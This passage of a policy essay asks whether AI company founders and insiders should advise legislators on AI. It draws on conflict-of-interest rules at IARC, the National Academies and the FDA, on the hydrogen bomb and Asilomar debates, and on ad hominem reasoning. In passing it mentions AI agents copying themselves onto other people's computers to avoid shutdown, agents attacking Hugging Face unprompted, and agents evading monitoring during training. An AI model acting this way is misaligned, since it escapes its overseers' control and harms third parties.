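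Speaker Johnson wanted a partnership with the AI companies because, he argued, Congress knew less than they did. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, replied that by this reasoning Congress could never regulate medicine, energy or aeroplanes. Members don't need a computer science degree, he wrote, to see that companies should be able to turn off an AI that goes rogue. Lieu is right that legislators can set such a goal without technical training, but writing a rule that achieves it is harder. If AI agents have copied themselves onto other people's computers, switching off the company's own machines won't stop them. Many of the engineers who might know what would work are employed by the companies, so whoever drafts the rule will have to question those engineers closely.

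### How other institutions divide the work

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, has long faced a similar problem. It judges whether chemicals and other exposures can cause cancer, and some of the people who know most about a chemical work for its manufacturer.

IARC's *Preamble* (2019), the rulebook for these reviews, assigns roles according to people's interests. A Working Group of scientists without conflicts of interest reviews the evidence and classifies the substance. An expert who has a conflict but also has critical knowledge can attend as an Invited Specialist. Invited Specialists join the discussions, but they can't chair a meeting, draft any passage that describes or interprets the cancer data, or take part in the evaluation. The only section they may help write is the one on exposure, which covers topics such as how a substance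 is made and used and how people come into contact with it.

This exception makes sense because a manufacturer's chemist knows where the product ends up, and other people can often check what he writes about it. But if he summarised the tumour studies, he could steer the evaluation without voting. A similar rule for AI might let an Anthropic researcher describe how the company trains and uses its models, while someone else writes the assessment of whether they are dangerous.

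IARC also limits informal influence. Everyone fills in a declaration of interests before IARC invites them, and the form covers public statements as well as shares, jobs and research money. About two months before the meeting, IARC publishes the participants' names with a summary of their interests so outsiders can point out anything missing. Observers, who may come from industry, must not lobby the other participants. They can speak only when the chair invites them, according to IARC's guidance.

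IARC goes further than Greer in one respect. Even the independent scientists in its Working Group make no recommendations about laws or regulation, which IARC leaves to governments.

The American Chemistry Council, which lobbies for chemical manufacturers, complains that IARC relegates experts from outside universities and research institutes to observer status, as if they all had a conflict. The council has an obvious interest in the matter, but a professor who has built a career on showing that a chemical is toxic may indeed find it as hard to change her mind as the manufacturer's chemist does. IARC usually lets the professor vote. Its voting members have generally published research on the substance or on people's exposure to it, and IARC trusts them because, in its experience, the great majority judge the evidence fairly.

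The US National Academies, which advise the federal government on science, have separate rules for the chemist and the professor. Their *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* (2021) normally keeps a person with a financial conflict off a committee. A conflict exists if the committee's work could directly and predictably affect the financial interests of the person, their spouse or their current employer. Assets worth less than $15,000 and diversified funds don't count. The Academies stress that finding a conflict is not a judgment of the person's character.

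The Academies don't disqualify a candidate for holding a strong opinion unless nothing the committee could learn or discuss would change it. They may instead balance the committee by appointing another member with a contrasting view.

Amodei could not ordinarily serve on an Academies committee about rules for frontier AI companies. Neither could Paul Christiano, because he is a director of OpenAI, or Jacob Coxon, if his OpenAI shares are worth $15,000 or more. Daniel Kokotajlo, who thinks AI will probably kill everyone, could serve if he had sold any shares he kept and was willing to listen. He would have to disclose his former job at OpenAI, because members must report relevant relationships from the past five years. The Academies might then balance him with someone like Heidy Khlaaf, who doubts predictions like his.

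The Academies' policy does not bar people for having helped create the problem. A founder who had sold all his shares and cut his ties to the company could join the committee after disclosing his past. Kiros's objection therefore needs a justification separate from ordinary conflict-of-interest rules.

Institutions don't always follow their own rules. Since 1997, federal law has required the Academies to seek a balance of views on federally funded committees and to avoid direct conflicts of interest unless the expertise is essential and unavailable elsewhere. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, later reported serious breaches of both requirements. It counted any relevant financial tie from the previous five years as a direct conflict, a standard the Academies said would make it nearly impossible to recruit qualified experts. The Project On Government Oversight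 thinks the 2021 policy is still too weak.

Recusal can also be much narrower than a ban. *Guideline on the Management of Patients With Lower Extremity Peripheral Artery Disease* (Gerhard-Herman, Gornik and colleagues, 2016) lists the sections on which each cardiologist in the writing group abstained. The vice chair, who had a stake in a company called Summit Doppler Systems, stayed in her post but did not vote on six sections. Similarly, an AI adviser with Nvidia shares could help design a system for reporting accidents but abstain from the vote on chip exports.

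### What happens when conflicted advisers vote

The best evidence on conflicted advisers comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), because it publishes its drug committees' transcripts and votes. The committees recommend whether to approve a drug, but the FDA makes the decision. It agreed with them in most cases from 2010 to 2021, according to *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*.

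In *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (2006), Lurie and colleagues examined all 221 meetings that the FDA's drug committees held from 2001 to 2004. They were not neutral either, since they worked at Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over disclosure. At 73% of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a financial conflict, but committee members recused themselves in only about 1% of cases.

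To find out whether the conflicts of interest mattered, the researchers took one yes-or-no question about a drug from each of 76 meetings. Members with a tie to any affected company were about 10% more likely to vote for the drug than colleagues on the same committee who had none. When the researchers excluded the conflicted members' votes, the margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, became more favourable at eight and stayed the same at four, but the outcome never changed.

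The Public Citizen team took this as a reason for stricter rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* reported that supporters of the FDA took it as proof that the existing rules worked. The newspaper also overstated the finding by applying it to all 221 meetings, although the vote analysis covered only 76.

The unchanged outcomes are weaker evidence than they seem, because a real bias could easily have left them all intact. Suppose a committee has nine members, each with an even chance of voting yes, and a financial tie raises one member's chance to 60%. That member decides the result only if the other eight split four to four, which happens 27% of the time, so the tie changes the result at fewer than 3% of such meetings. Across 43 meetings, the number in the recount, it would change about one result on average, and fewer in practice because many committees are nearly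 unanimous.

Bias matters more when several members share it and the vote is close. In 2005 a committee considered three painkillers that carried heart risks. Members who had received consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the votes of the members with conflicts, the committee would have recommended taking two of the drugs off the market. Lurie's study excluded this meeting because it took place after 2004 and the FDA did not class it as product-specific.

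The FDA objected that Lurie's team had misunderstood what a conflict is. The effect was clearest among members with ties to a competitor of the drug's maker, and a member who owns shares in a competitor seems to vote against his own interest when he supports the drug. Golec and Vernon (2009) repeat this objection in *What's the "Interest" in FDA Drug Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest?*, for which the FDA gave Vernon money and data. One answer, which Lurie's team had suggested, is that doctors who take money from any drug company may simply be friendlier to the industry, in which case the payment would be a sign of a settled view.

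Genevieve Pham-Kanter tested the question on far more votes. In *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), she analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She compared members with and without financial ties and reported odds ratios. If a member without ties has an even chance of supporting the drug's maker, her ratios imply the following chances for members with ties.

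| The member's ties | Odds ratio | Chance of supporting the maker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| Only to the maker | 1.49 | 60% |
| To the maker and its competitors | 1.16 (not statistically significant) | 54% |
| A seat on an advisory board, for the maker alone | 4.97 | 83% |

Having more ties did not make a member more biased. Pham-Kanter told Relias Media that members who worked for several companies may have depended less on any one of them, or may have been more expert or more sceptical to begin with. Owning part of the company was among the ties associated with the strongest bias. Her results concern individual votes, so we can't tell from them how often a committee would have reached a different decision without its conflicted members.

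If the pattern holds for AI, a professor who has consulted for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic is less worrying than one who advises Anthropic alone, and an employee with shares is more worrying than either.

Neither study can show how someone with an enormous stake would vote, because the FDA excludes such people before the meeting. During the period Lurie studied, it automatically barred anyone with more than $100,000 invested in an affected company. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a review by Congress's auditors, describes a member who needed a waiver in January 2025 for shares worth between $25,000 and $50,000 in two competing firms. Anthropic's founders each own shares worth billions of dollars, so we can't safely assume that their votes would differ from other people's by only 10%.

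### Witnesses can be biased too

Taking away an adviser's vote doesn't make his evidence reliable. At FDA advisory committee meetings, members of the public can speak but not vote. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a review of 18 studies by Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, found mixed evidence linking members' votes to financial conflicts, but consistent evidence of a link for public speakers' testimony. The odds of favourable testimony were three to six times higher among speakers who disclosed a financial conflict.

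Companies may achieve this without changing anybody's mind, by looking for patients the drug has helped and paying for their flights. Lurie's team counted 47 cases in which the maker had flown a speaker to a meeting. Each patient may be honest, but the committee hears from too few of those the drug failed. It is uncertain whether this changes votes, and Mass General Brigham's *Positive experiences, conflicts of interest dominate FDA drug advisory meetings*, which reports on research by Rand and others, notes that their study was not designed to measure it.

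An AI company can select its witnesses in the same way. It can send Congress a sincere researcher who works on the safety measures that succeeded, and no one who works on those that failed. Legislators can reduce the problem by choosing the witnesses themselves, asking for the company's records and inviting someone who disagrees. They can also require witnesses to disclose their interests, which the FDA only encourages public speakers to do. In the Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025), a researcher who favours disclosure said that experts often work with drug makers and "you still want to hear their expertise".

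Greer's preferred advisers need the same scrutiny. FDA committees usually include a consumer representative and a patient representative, who speak for the public much as Greer wants civil society to. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, looked up the advocacy groups these representatives belonged to. At 38% of meetings between 2013 and 2022, at least one of them was active in a group that took money from drug companies. At 11% of meetings, the money came from the maker of the drug under review. Often nobody at the meeting mentioned the connection.

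These figures don't show that the representatives voted differently. But a legislator who asks Amodei about his shares should also ask an AI advocacy group about its donors, whether the money comes from AI investors, chip makers or effective altruists.

### The scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb

Most of the drug advisers had not created the drugs they judged, but Kiros's complaint is about people who built the dangerous technology. The best-known case of such people advising a government is the American debate over the hydrogen bomb.

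The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Some American scientists and officials then wanted an all-out effort to build the "Super", a fusion weapon that could be a thousand times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. At the end of October, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee of outside experts whether to pursue it. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, chaired the committee. Its members included Enrico Fermi, who had led the building of the first nuclear reactor, and several others who had worked on the wartime project.

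All eight members present advised against the effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Six of them thought the United States should never build it. The other two, Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi, called it "necessarily an evil thing" and wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. The ninth member, Glenn Seaborg, was abroad and had written that he reluctantly leaned toward going ahead. President Truman overruled the committee in January 1950, and the United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952.

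The committee's advice shows that people who build a weapon do not always want a bigger one. It also shows that experts can give useful facts and still lose the argument. The committee estimated that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, and the work took about three. Truman could accept that estimate and reject the committee's moral and political judgement. IARC would have asked the committee only for the estimate.

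But we can learn little from the case about how far to trust builders in general. Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence had also worked on the atomic bomb, and they campaigned for the hydrogen bomb. The committee's members also didn't own shares in a company that would gain or lose a fortune from the decision. Historians still disagree about whether the committee's advice was wise. The Soviet Union tested a weapon partly based on fusion in 1953, and Andrei Sakharov, who helped design it, later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or weakness.

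In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance, and the charges against him included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The commission based its final decision on his character and associations, but other advisers could hardly have missed the warning that their advice might be used against them.

### The geneticists at Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and make the result multiply in bacteria. Some of them worried that a bacterium carrying, say, a gene from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg, who had done some of the pioneering work, and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they did.

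About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should follow. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments with higher estimated risk. For the more dangerous experiments, they wanted to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, and they postponed a few experiments. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, based its guidelines of June 1976 on these proposals.

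Asilomar is strong evidence that people who create a technology can spot a danger early and hold back their own work. The outsiders who might have regulated the technology barely knew it existed. But the scientists also decided which dangers counted. The organisers concentrated on laboratory accidents and left aside biological weapons and the ethics of changing human genes. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private.

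The scientists also gave up fairly little by pausing. Most of them worked at universities, and they stood to lose months of work and perhaps a discovery. Genentech, the first company set up to exploit the method, was not founded until 1976. Berg wrote in 2008 that such a meeting would be much harder to repeat, because so many biologists now had commercial interests. Amodei is asking for something similar from companies that have promised hundreds of billions of dollars to their suppliers.

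An episode the next year is closer to what Greer wants. When Harvard planned a laboratory for the new research, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments and appointed a board of local residents, none of whom did that kind of work. The board questioned scientists on both sides for months. Early in 1977 it recommended letting the research go ahead with a few safeguards beyond the federal ones, and the council wrote them into law.

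Cambridge had advantages that Congress lacks when it comes to AI. Biologists published their methods, and plenty of qualified people outside Harvard could tell the board if a witness was wrong.

### What exclusion can cost

A rule that excludes the best-informed people may do more harm than their bias would have done. The FDA's experience supports this objection. In 2007 Congress capped the number of waivers the agency could give to advisers with conflicts of interest. In *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, Cooper and Golec (2019) studied the committees' votes on new drugs. They found that after Congress in effect excluded members with conflicts, the average member's expertise dropped sharply and the committees became more inclined to approve drugs. People who supported the law because they thought industry money made committees too lenient had wanted the opposite effect.

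Knowledge of frontier AI is much more concentrated than knowledge of drugs. Thousands of doctors prescribe a new medicine and can see what it does to patients. Only a few companies have trained the most capable AI models, and much of what they learned is secret. An advisory panel without anyone who has done this work might accept a company's reassuring test results because none of its members know which test is missing.

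Policymakers can't easily avoid conflicts of interest by turning to academics, because researchers who know frontier AI well have often worked with the companies. IAP, a worldwide network of science academies, observes that the most competent people in a field often hold positions that look like conflicts of interest, and that these positions may give them insight a panel needs. It concludes that rigid rules would not work.

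A defender of Greer's position can reply that Cooper and Golec studied the loss of expert members, whereas she would keep them as witnesses. Under IARC's rules, a conflicted specialist attends the discussion and can tell the group that it has misread the evidence. Citeline's *Current, Former US FDA Advisory Committee Members' Reform Idea* describes a survey in which current and former FDA advisers overwhelmingly wanted conflicted experts to take part without voting. The FDA once drafted a rule to stop members with financial conflicts from voting but dropped it, according to the Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Policy Allows Members With Financial Conflicts To Vote*.

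This reply is largely convincing, though nobody seems to have tested whether a committee learns as much from a non-voting expert as from a full member. An expert without a vote may prepare less carefully or not come at all. Non-voting experts can also influence the members who vote, so denying them a vote reduces their power but doesn't remove it.

Independent experts may also be easier to find than officials assume. In Lurie's study, 7 of the 16 drug committees kept their conflict rates at or below 20%. The National Academies' exception is a sensible test for cases where independent experts are harder to find. Before the Academies appoint someone with a conflict, they must look for an available person with the same expertise and no conflict, and they must publish the conflict if the search fails. An AI panel could apply this test to each question separately. It might well need someone from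 a frontier AI company to explain how agents evade monitoring during training, but it could find independent people to judge liability, the powers of inspectors or the size of fines.

A government could also help former employees give up their stake. Now that Anthropic is publicly traded, they can sell their shares once any restrictions on early sales expire, and the government could pay them well enough to make the sacrifice bearable.

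Officials can abuse the power to exclude people. In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, removed all 17 members of a committee that advises on vaccines, after complaining that most of them had received substantial funding from drug companies. PharmaVoice reports that the rate of conflicts on that committee had fallen from nearly 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. An official who dislikes a warning about AI could use the same accusation against the people who give it. Published rules with fixed thresholds would make this harder, but writing them takes persistence. In 2019 the FDA withdrew its guidance on judging its advisers' financial conflicts, and by March 2026 it had not replaced it.

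## Whether the race would have come without them

When Kiros wrote about "the very people who got us into this mess", she could have meant any of these claims:

- Without the advocates there would have been no AI race.
- There would have been a race, but it would have come later.
- The race would have come at about the same time, with other people and companies in it.

Judging by the history, the race would very likely have happened without the advocates. It could plausibly have started later, though nobody knows by how much, and the participants would certainly have been different. If there would have been no race without them, the advocates share responsibility for all of the danger. If they brought it forward by two years, they left the world two fewer years to prepare. If they only changed who takes part, they may even have done some good, provided they are more careful than the people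 they displaced.

### What was coming anyway

In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a contest in which programs had to identify the objects in photographs. Each program could make five guesses per picture. Their neural network, AlexNet, missed the right answer about 15% of the time, compared with 26% for the runner-up. They had trained it on two graphics cards made for video games.

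The three then formed a company with no products. According to Cade Metz's *Genius Makers*, Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind all bid for it. Google bought it for $44 million (Fortune, 2024). Only DeepMind had links to the AI risk movement, so large American and Chinese companies were already competing for this technology three years before OpenAI existed, and for ordinary commercial reasons. According to Hinton's Nobel lecture, his students had shown by 2009 that neural networks could recognise speech slightly better than the best existing methods, and Google later used the technique to improve Android phones.

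Google started its Google Brain laboratory in 2011. Facebook hired Yann LeCun to run an AI laboratory in 2013, and Baidu opened one in California the next year. In 2017, a Google team working on machine translation invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. A transformer compares all the words in a passage with one another at the same time, so a company can train it quickly on many chips. Companies had reason to want that speed whatever they believed about superintelligence.

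Computing power was also getting cheaper. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu estimated in 2022 that the computing power a dollar buys in graphics processors had doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, the cost of training a given model falls to a tenth in roughly eight years. So even if nobody else had been willing to spend more than a tenth of what OpenAI spent on GPT-3 in 2020, cheaper chips alone would have made a similar model affordable by about 2028. Better training methods would have shortened the wait.

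Chinese developers have shown that they can follow quickly, but not that they would have gone first, so they are limited evidence that the race would have come anyway. In July 2017, two months after DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie at Go, China's government published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Chinese organisations announced their first very large language models in 2021, after GPT-3.

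### What the advocates sped up

Google and Facebook wanted better products, and few people in either company talked about building AGI. According to Fortune (2025), Altman told Bloomberg that it was "impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014", and that people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to work on it. Founders tend to overstate how isolated they were, but DeepMind's early dependence on a few unusual investors also suggests that AGI was far from mainstream. Money from Thiel and Tallinn in 2010 and 2011 mattered more than a far larger sum would have after AlexNet.

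OpenAI also brought together people who might otherwise have stayed apart. Everybody kept recommending Sutskever to Altman, who pursued him and hired him away from Google. Sutskever and Amodei both believed that neural networks would keep improving if they became much larger, and at OpenAI they could bet the company's budget on it.

The effect of that bet is visible in the size of the models. Nvidia announced a language model with 8.3 billion parameters in August 2019, and Microsoft announced one with 17 billion six months later. If other companies had kept doubling at that pace, they would have reached GPT-3's 175 billion parameters around autumn 2021. OpenAI got there in May 2020, almost a year and a half earlier. This is a crude extrapolation from two models. The true gap could be longer, because both companies were already responding to OpenAI's GPT-2.

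The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 probably made less difference to the technology. Google had built a capable chatbot, Meena, by January 2020 but would not release it. Two of its makers left and founded Character.AI, which opened its own chatbot to the public two months before ChatGPT. City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round* recalls that Google's management reportedly declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. On 6 February 2023, ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, Google launched a test version of its chatbot Bard, which *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* (Bove, 2023) describes as an answer to the mounting competition. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, later said that Google would probably have launched a chatbot "a few months down the line" anyway, though it still had many problems, according to NDTV. He has an obvious reason to say that Google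 was close behind, but a company can hardly build such a product from nothing in ten weeks.

ChatGPT changed the other companies' behaviour more than their abilities. Google moved whole teams to speed up its AI work, and investors who had ignored language models began to fund them.

The founding of OpenAI may have changed the race in a similar way. Windows Central reports Daniel Kokotajlo's claim that Demis Hassabis planned to reach AGI first and use DeepMind's lead to make it safe, until Musk, Altman and Sutskever started a rival. If Kokotajlo is right, OpenAI's founders turned one company's lead into a contest. But the plan probably would not have worked, because Google owned DeepMind from 2014 and might have demanded products, and Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu would not have waited.

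### How large the effect was

No published study measures how much the advocates sped up the arrival of powerful AI. There are only guesses, mostly by people who were involved.

Paul Christiano estimated his own effect in a footnote to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, his defence of training AI on human feedback. He put himself among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not in the top ten. He guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. The figures are consistent, since 0.3% of three years is a little over three days. He called them wild guesses, and he would prefer the effect to be small.

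In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic argued that ChatGPT had caused about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and put total investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion. The reply, apparently from Christiano, was that an increase of 2% to 5% in a single year would bring AGI less than a week closer. Allowing for other effects, he estimated that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. The critic thought that money drawn in by ChatGPT was three to five times as harmful as other AI investment, because more of it went directly towards AGI. Even multiplying the whole estimate by five gives at most 20 weeks. But the critic also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much fiercer, which a calculation based on investment would not capture.

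Another critic guessed in 2023 that Anthropic's existence had brought powerful AI three to five months closer, mainly by pushing OpenAI to release its products sooner. Earlier releases probably had a smaller effect than that, because OpenAI and Google would have kept training larger models whether or not the public could use the current ones. Releasing a product three months early therefore doesn't bring every later advance forward by three months.

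Each of these estimates removes one person, product or company from a race that otherwise goes on as before. Critics of the advocates are asking what would have happened if nobody who feared AI had funded DeepMind, founded OpenAI or left it to start Anthropic. That combined effect could be large even if each individual effect is small. For example, if 100 people each sped up progress by 0.3%, together they sped it up by about 30%, or nearly an extra year of progress over three years. The companies also provoked one another, so removing all three would have a larger effect than the sum of removing each alone.

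Without these advocates, large language models might have arrived a year or two later, which would fit the dates of GPT-3 and its competitors. Even a rough figure for AGI would be made up, because AGI doesn't clearly exist yet and may need other methods.

### The defence that someone else would have done it

Hinton called this defence "the normal excuse" when he spoke of his regret in 2023 (Fortune, 2023), which suggests that it did not console him completely.

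It may also understate Hinton's role. In his Nobel lecture in December 2024, he said that his early networks had helped convince researchers that deep neural networks could work, when they had thought they never would. LeCun and Yoshua Bengio were working on similar ideas, so somebody would probably have shown this without him, but perhaps several years later.

By then Hinton was giving a different defence. CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024) quotes him saying that in the same circumstances he would do the same again, though he wished he had thought about safety earlier. He said he felt no guilty regret, which he defined as regret for doing something you knew at the time you shouldn't. In a later interview, TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he explained that he had believed AI would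 mostly do good.

This is a better defence because it doesn't require him to know what other scientists would have done. But Altman and Amodei can't use it, because both already believed that AI could be catastrophic when they founded their companies in 2015 and 2021. They have to rely on the claim that others would have gone ahead without them.

#### Why it doesn't settle the matter

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, a chemist who badly needs work, is offered a job developing chemical weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a man with no such scruples, who will pursue the research more zealously. Williams thought a utilitarian would have to tell George to take the job. He considered this a serious flaw in utilitarianism, because the theory gives George no special responsibility for his own actions.

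Even if Williams is wrong, the defence can show only that George's decision made little difference to how many weapons exist, not that making weapons is acceptable. It also gives George no credit unless he slows the work down once he is there.

Another problem with this defence is that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could each say that the others would have built powerful AI, which would leave nobody responsible for a race that all four are running. Their predictions are also partly self-fulfilling. Altman wanted to start an AI project in 2015 partly so that Google would not get there first, and Google hurried in 2022 because of what his company, OpenAI, had built.

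The prediction that someone else would do it anyway is sometimes correct. On 1 October 2022 Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, "before Stability or someone else does". He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to raise money. The email came out in Musk's lawsuit, and Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces it. After the email, OpenAI didn't release an open language model until 2025. But Meta gave researchers a model of roughly this kind in February 2023, less than five months after the email, and within about a week somebody leaked it to the public.

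#### Why companies still use it

The defence lets a company ask who should build AI instead of whether to build it. Alexander made the case in 2022 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He argued that campaigners could most easily shame the companies that took AI risk seriously, and that if those companies slowed down, less careful ones such as Facebook would take the lead. He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to build it in 2044. He had made the dates up, and he admitted that the answer might change if the real choice were between 2030 and 2060, because 30 more years of research could make AI much safer. The argument therefore depends on how long the delay would be, which nobody has managed to estimate.

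Amodei (2026) makes a similar argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he recalls the "haunting question" of whether to work on AI at all. Part of his answer was that when many organisations can build powerful AI, it matters enormously how they do it, because developers choose the safeguards and decide whether to hold back a dangerous model. In his September essay he added that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

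Amodei's argument depends on Anthropic having made AI much safer without much affecting how fast it develops. That is possible, but a company that forces its competitors to copy its safety measures will probably force them to match its products too.

The defence also gets weaker as a company moves ahead. In 2021 Anthropic was a small newcomer, and the race would have been much the same without it. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that by September 2026 Anthropic was winning, and Alberto thought in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI were well ahead of everyone else. If one of two leaders slowed down, the other would have less reason to hurry. Earlier in 2026 Amodei had written that if one company didn't build powerful AI, others would build it nearly as fast, and that even slowing its development substantially was unrealistic.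 But his September proposal assumes that a few companies can set the pace if they agree.

Karpf argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies can profitably do. That is the best reply a legislator can give to the defence that the race would have happened anyway. A founder can decide only for his own company, but a law can also bind his competitors. If a company says it can't stop because others would continue, that is a reason for Congress to restrain all of them.

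### Warning and building

The charge of having created the race fits people who built or funded frontier AI much better than people who only warned about it. Many advocates warned about AI and also helped create it. Christiano and Amodei built it, and Tallinn funded it. Alexander and Hoffman argued against OpenAI's approach and did not build AI.

Yudkowsky has a mixed record. He originally wanted to accelerate the singularity, and he inspired one of DeepMind's founders, according to *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025). Nobody ignored his advice in that case, and he bears some responsibility for what followed.

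OpenAI is different if Yudkowsky and Soares did warn Altman and Musk before it was founded. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, they write that they called the plan foolish and likely to increase the danger. They cite no record of these conversations and have an interest in remembering them this way. But the claim is plausible, since someone else sent Musk a written objection to OpenAI's plans within weeks of its launch.

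Suppose a geologist warns that drilling into a huge gas field would cause an earthquake, and a company that had never heard of the field reads the warning, drills there, and causes one. The geologist helped to cause the earthquake, because the company would not otherwise have known where to drill. But the company knew the danger and drilled against his advice, so it deserves most of the blame. He deserves some of it if he could see that drillers were his most eager readers and kept publishing maps anyway.

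By Landau-Taylor's account, the head of Yudkowsky's institute accepted as early as 2013 that its campaign might speed up AI, so the advocates had some idea of who was listening. If they had kept quiet, Google, Facebook and Baidu would still have been developing AI, and fewer people would have been studying how it could go wrong. Critics can fairly say that Yudkowsky misjudged his audience, but it is unfair to treat Altman's decision to found OpenAI as if Yudkowsky had made it. A government might remember that misjudgment when it decides how publicly to discuss a dangerous capability.

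## How far a speaker's past and interests should change belief

A senator who agrees with Kiros that Amodei helped get the world into this mess still has to decide how much of his warning to believe. The senator could set aside who he is and examine his reasons, or treat his past and his shares as evidence about whether to trust him. The better approach depends on how much of what he says the senator can check.

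### When an attack on the speaker is fair

Logic textbooks usually class an attack on the speaker as a fallacy, the *ad hominem*. *Why There Is No Argumentum Ad Hominem Fallacy* (2006) reports that they distinguish three kinds: plain abuse; the circumstantial attack, which traces a person's view to self-interest or dogma; and the *tu quoque*, which answers a critic by pointing out that he has done the same thing. Trump's remark about the "perfect little angel" was abuse. Sacks made a circumstantial attack when he accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, and anyone who tells Amodei to stop building AI before he complains about it is using the *tu quoque*.

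The philosopher Douglas Walton thought this blanket verdict too strict. Scientific American summarises his view that personal attacks are usually fallacious but can be legitimate when the speaker's character bears on the point at issue. *Formalization of the Ad Hominem Argumentation Scheme* treats the circumstantial attack as defeasible, meaning it can give a reason for doubt until somebody answers it, and pairs it with critical questions for testing each case. If the speaker is advising on AI, policymakers would ask whether the adviser has the alleged stake, whether it would push him towards this claim or away from it, and whether anything he says has to be taken on trust.

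How much an argument depends on Amodei's word matters most. Suppose he argues that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked, that later models will be more capable, and that a later swarm could therefore do more damage unless safeguards also improve. The senator's staff can check the attack against OpenAI's own admission, compare successive models' test results, and judge whether the conclusion follows. This argument would be equally good whoever made it, so Amodei's shares are irrelevant.

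When Paul Christiano, a director of OpenAI, says there is a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months, listeners can't examine everything he has seen or retrace how he weighed it. They have to rely partly on his judgement and honesty, so they can fairly ask about both.

Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that biases, particularly unconscious ones, can make a personal attack seem effective even to someone who recognises that it is irrelevant. A senator who dislikes billionaires, for example, may think Amodei's argument is weaker than it is. She could guard against this by asking an assistant to write out the argument without his name.

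### Goldman's tests for choosing between experts

When the senator can't check a claim, she faces the problem that the philosopher Alvin Goldman discussed in *Experts* (2001): how a novice can choose between experts who disagree without becoming an expert. Goldman suggested five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts give, how many other experts agree with them, what qualified judges think of them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

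A novice can't verify most of an expert's premises, but she may notice that one expert keeps rebutting the other's points without being rebutted in return. Goldman thinks this is some evidence of greater expertise. He warns that quickness and polish are much weaker signs, because people can train for them. The heads of AI companies have had plenty of practice persuading investors, so the senator can learn little from a smooth performance at a hearing. She can learn more from Amodei's written reply to Calvin's nine complaints, because she can check which ones he answered.

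The judgement of other experts, including the prizes and degrees they award, can rule out cranks. It won't settle the main dispute about AI, because Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared a Turing Award but disagree about the danger.

On interests, Goldman cites a comparison of economic analyses of new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by non-profits, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap doesn't prove that the companies' researchers were wrong, because a company may pay mainly for studies of drugs it expects to do well. Goldman's advice covers a narrow case. If a novice has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no such evidence about the rival and nothing else to go on, she should favour the rival. With AI, however, both sides usually have a stake, as Amodei and Nvidia's Jensen Huang do.

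Goldman worried more about a bias that affects a whole field, because asking more members of the field won't reveal it. His example was researchers who habitually exaggerate their evidence to win funding. AI safety researchers could exaggerate the danger of AI to win grants, and other AI researchers could exaggerate its promise for the same reason.

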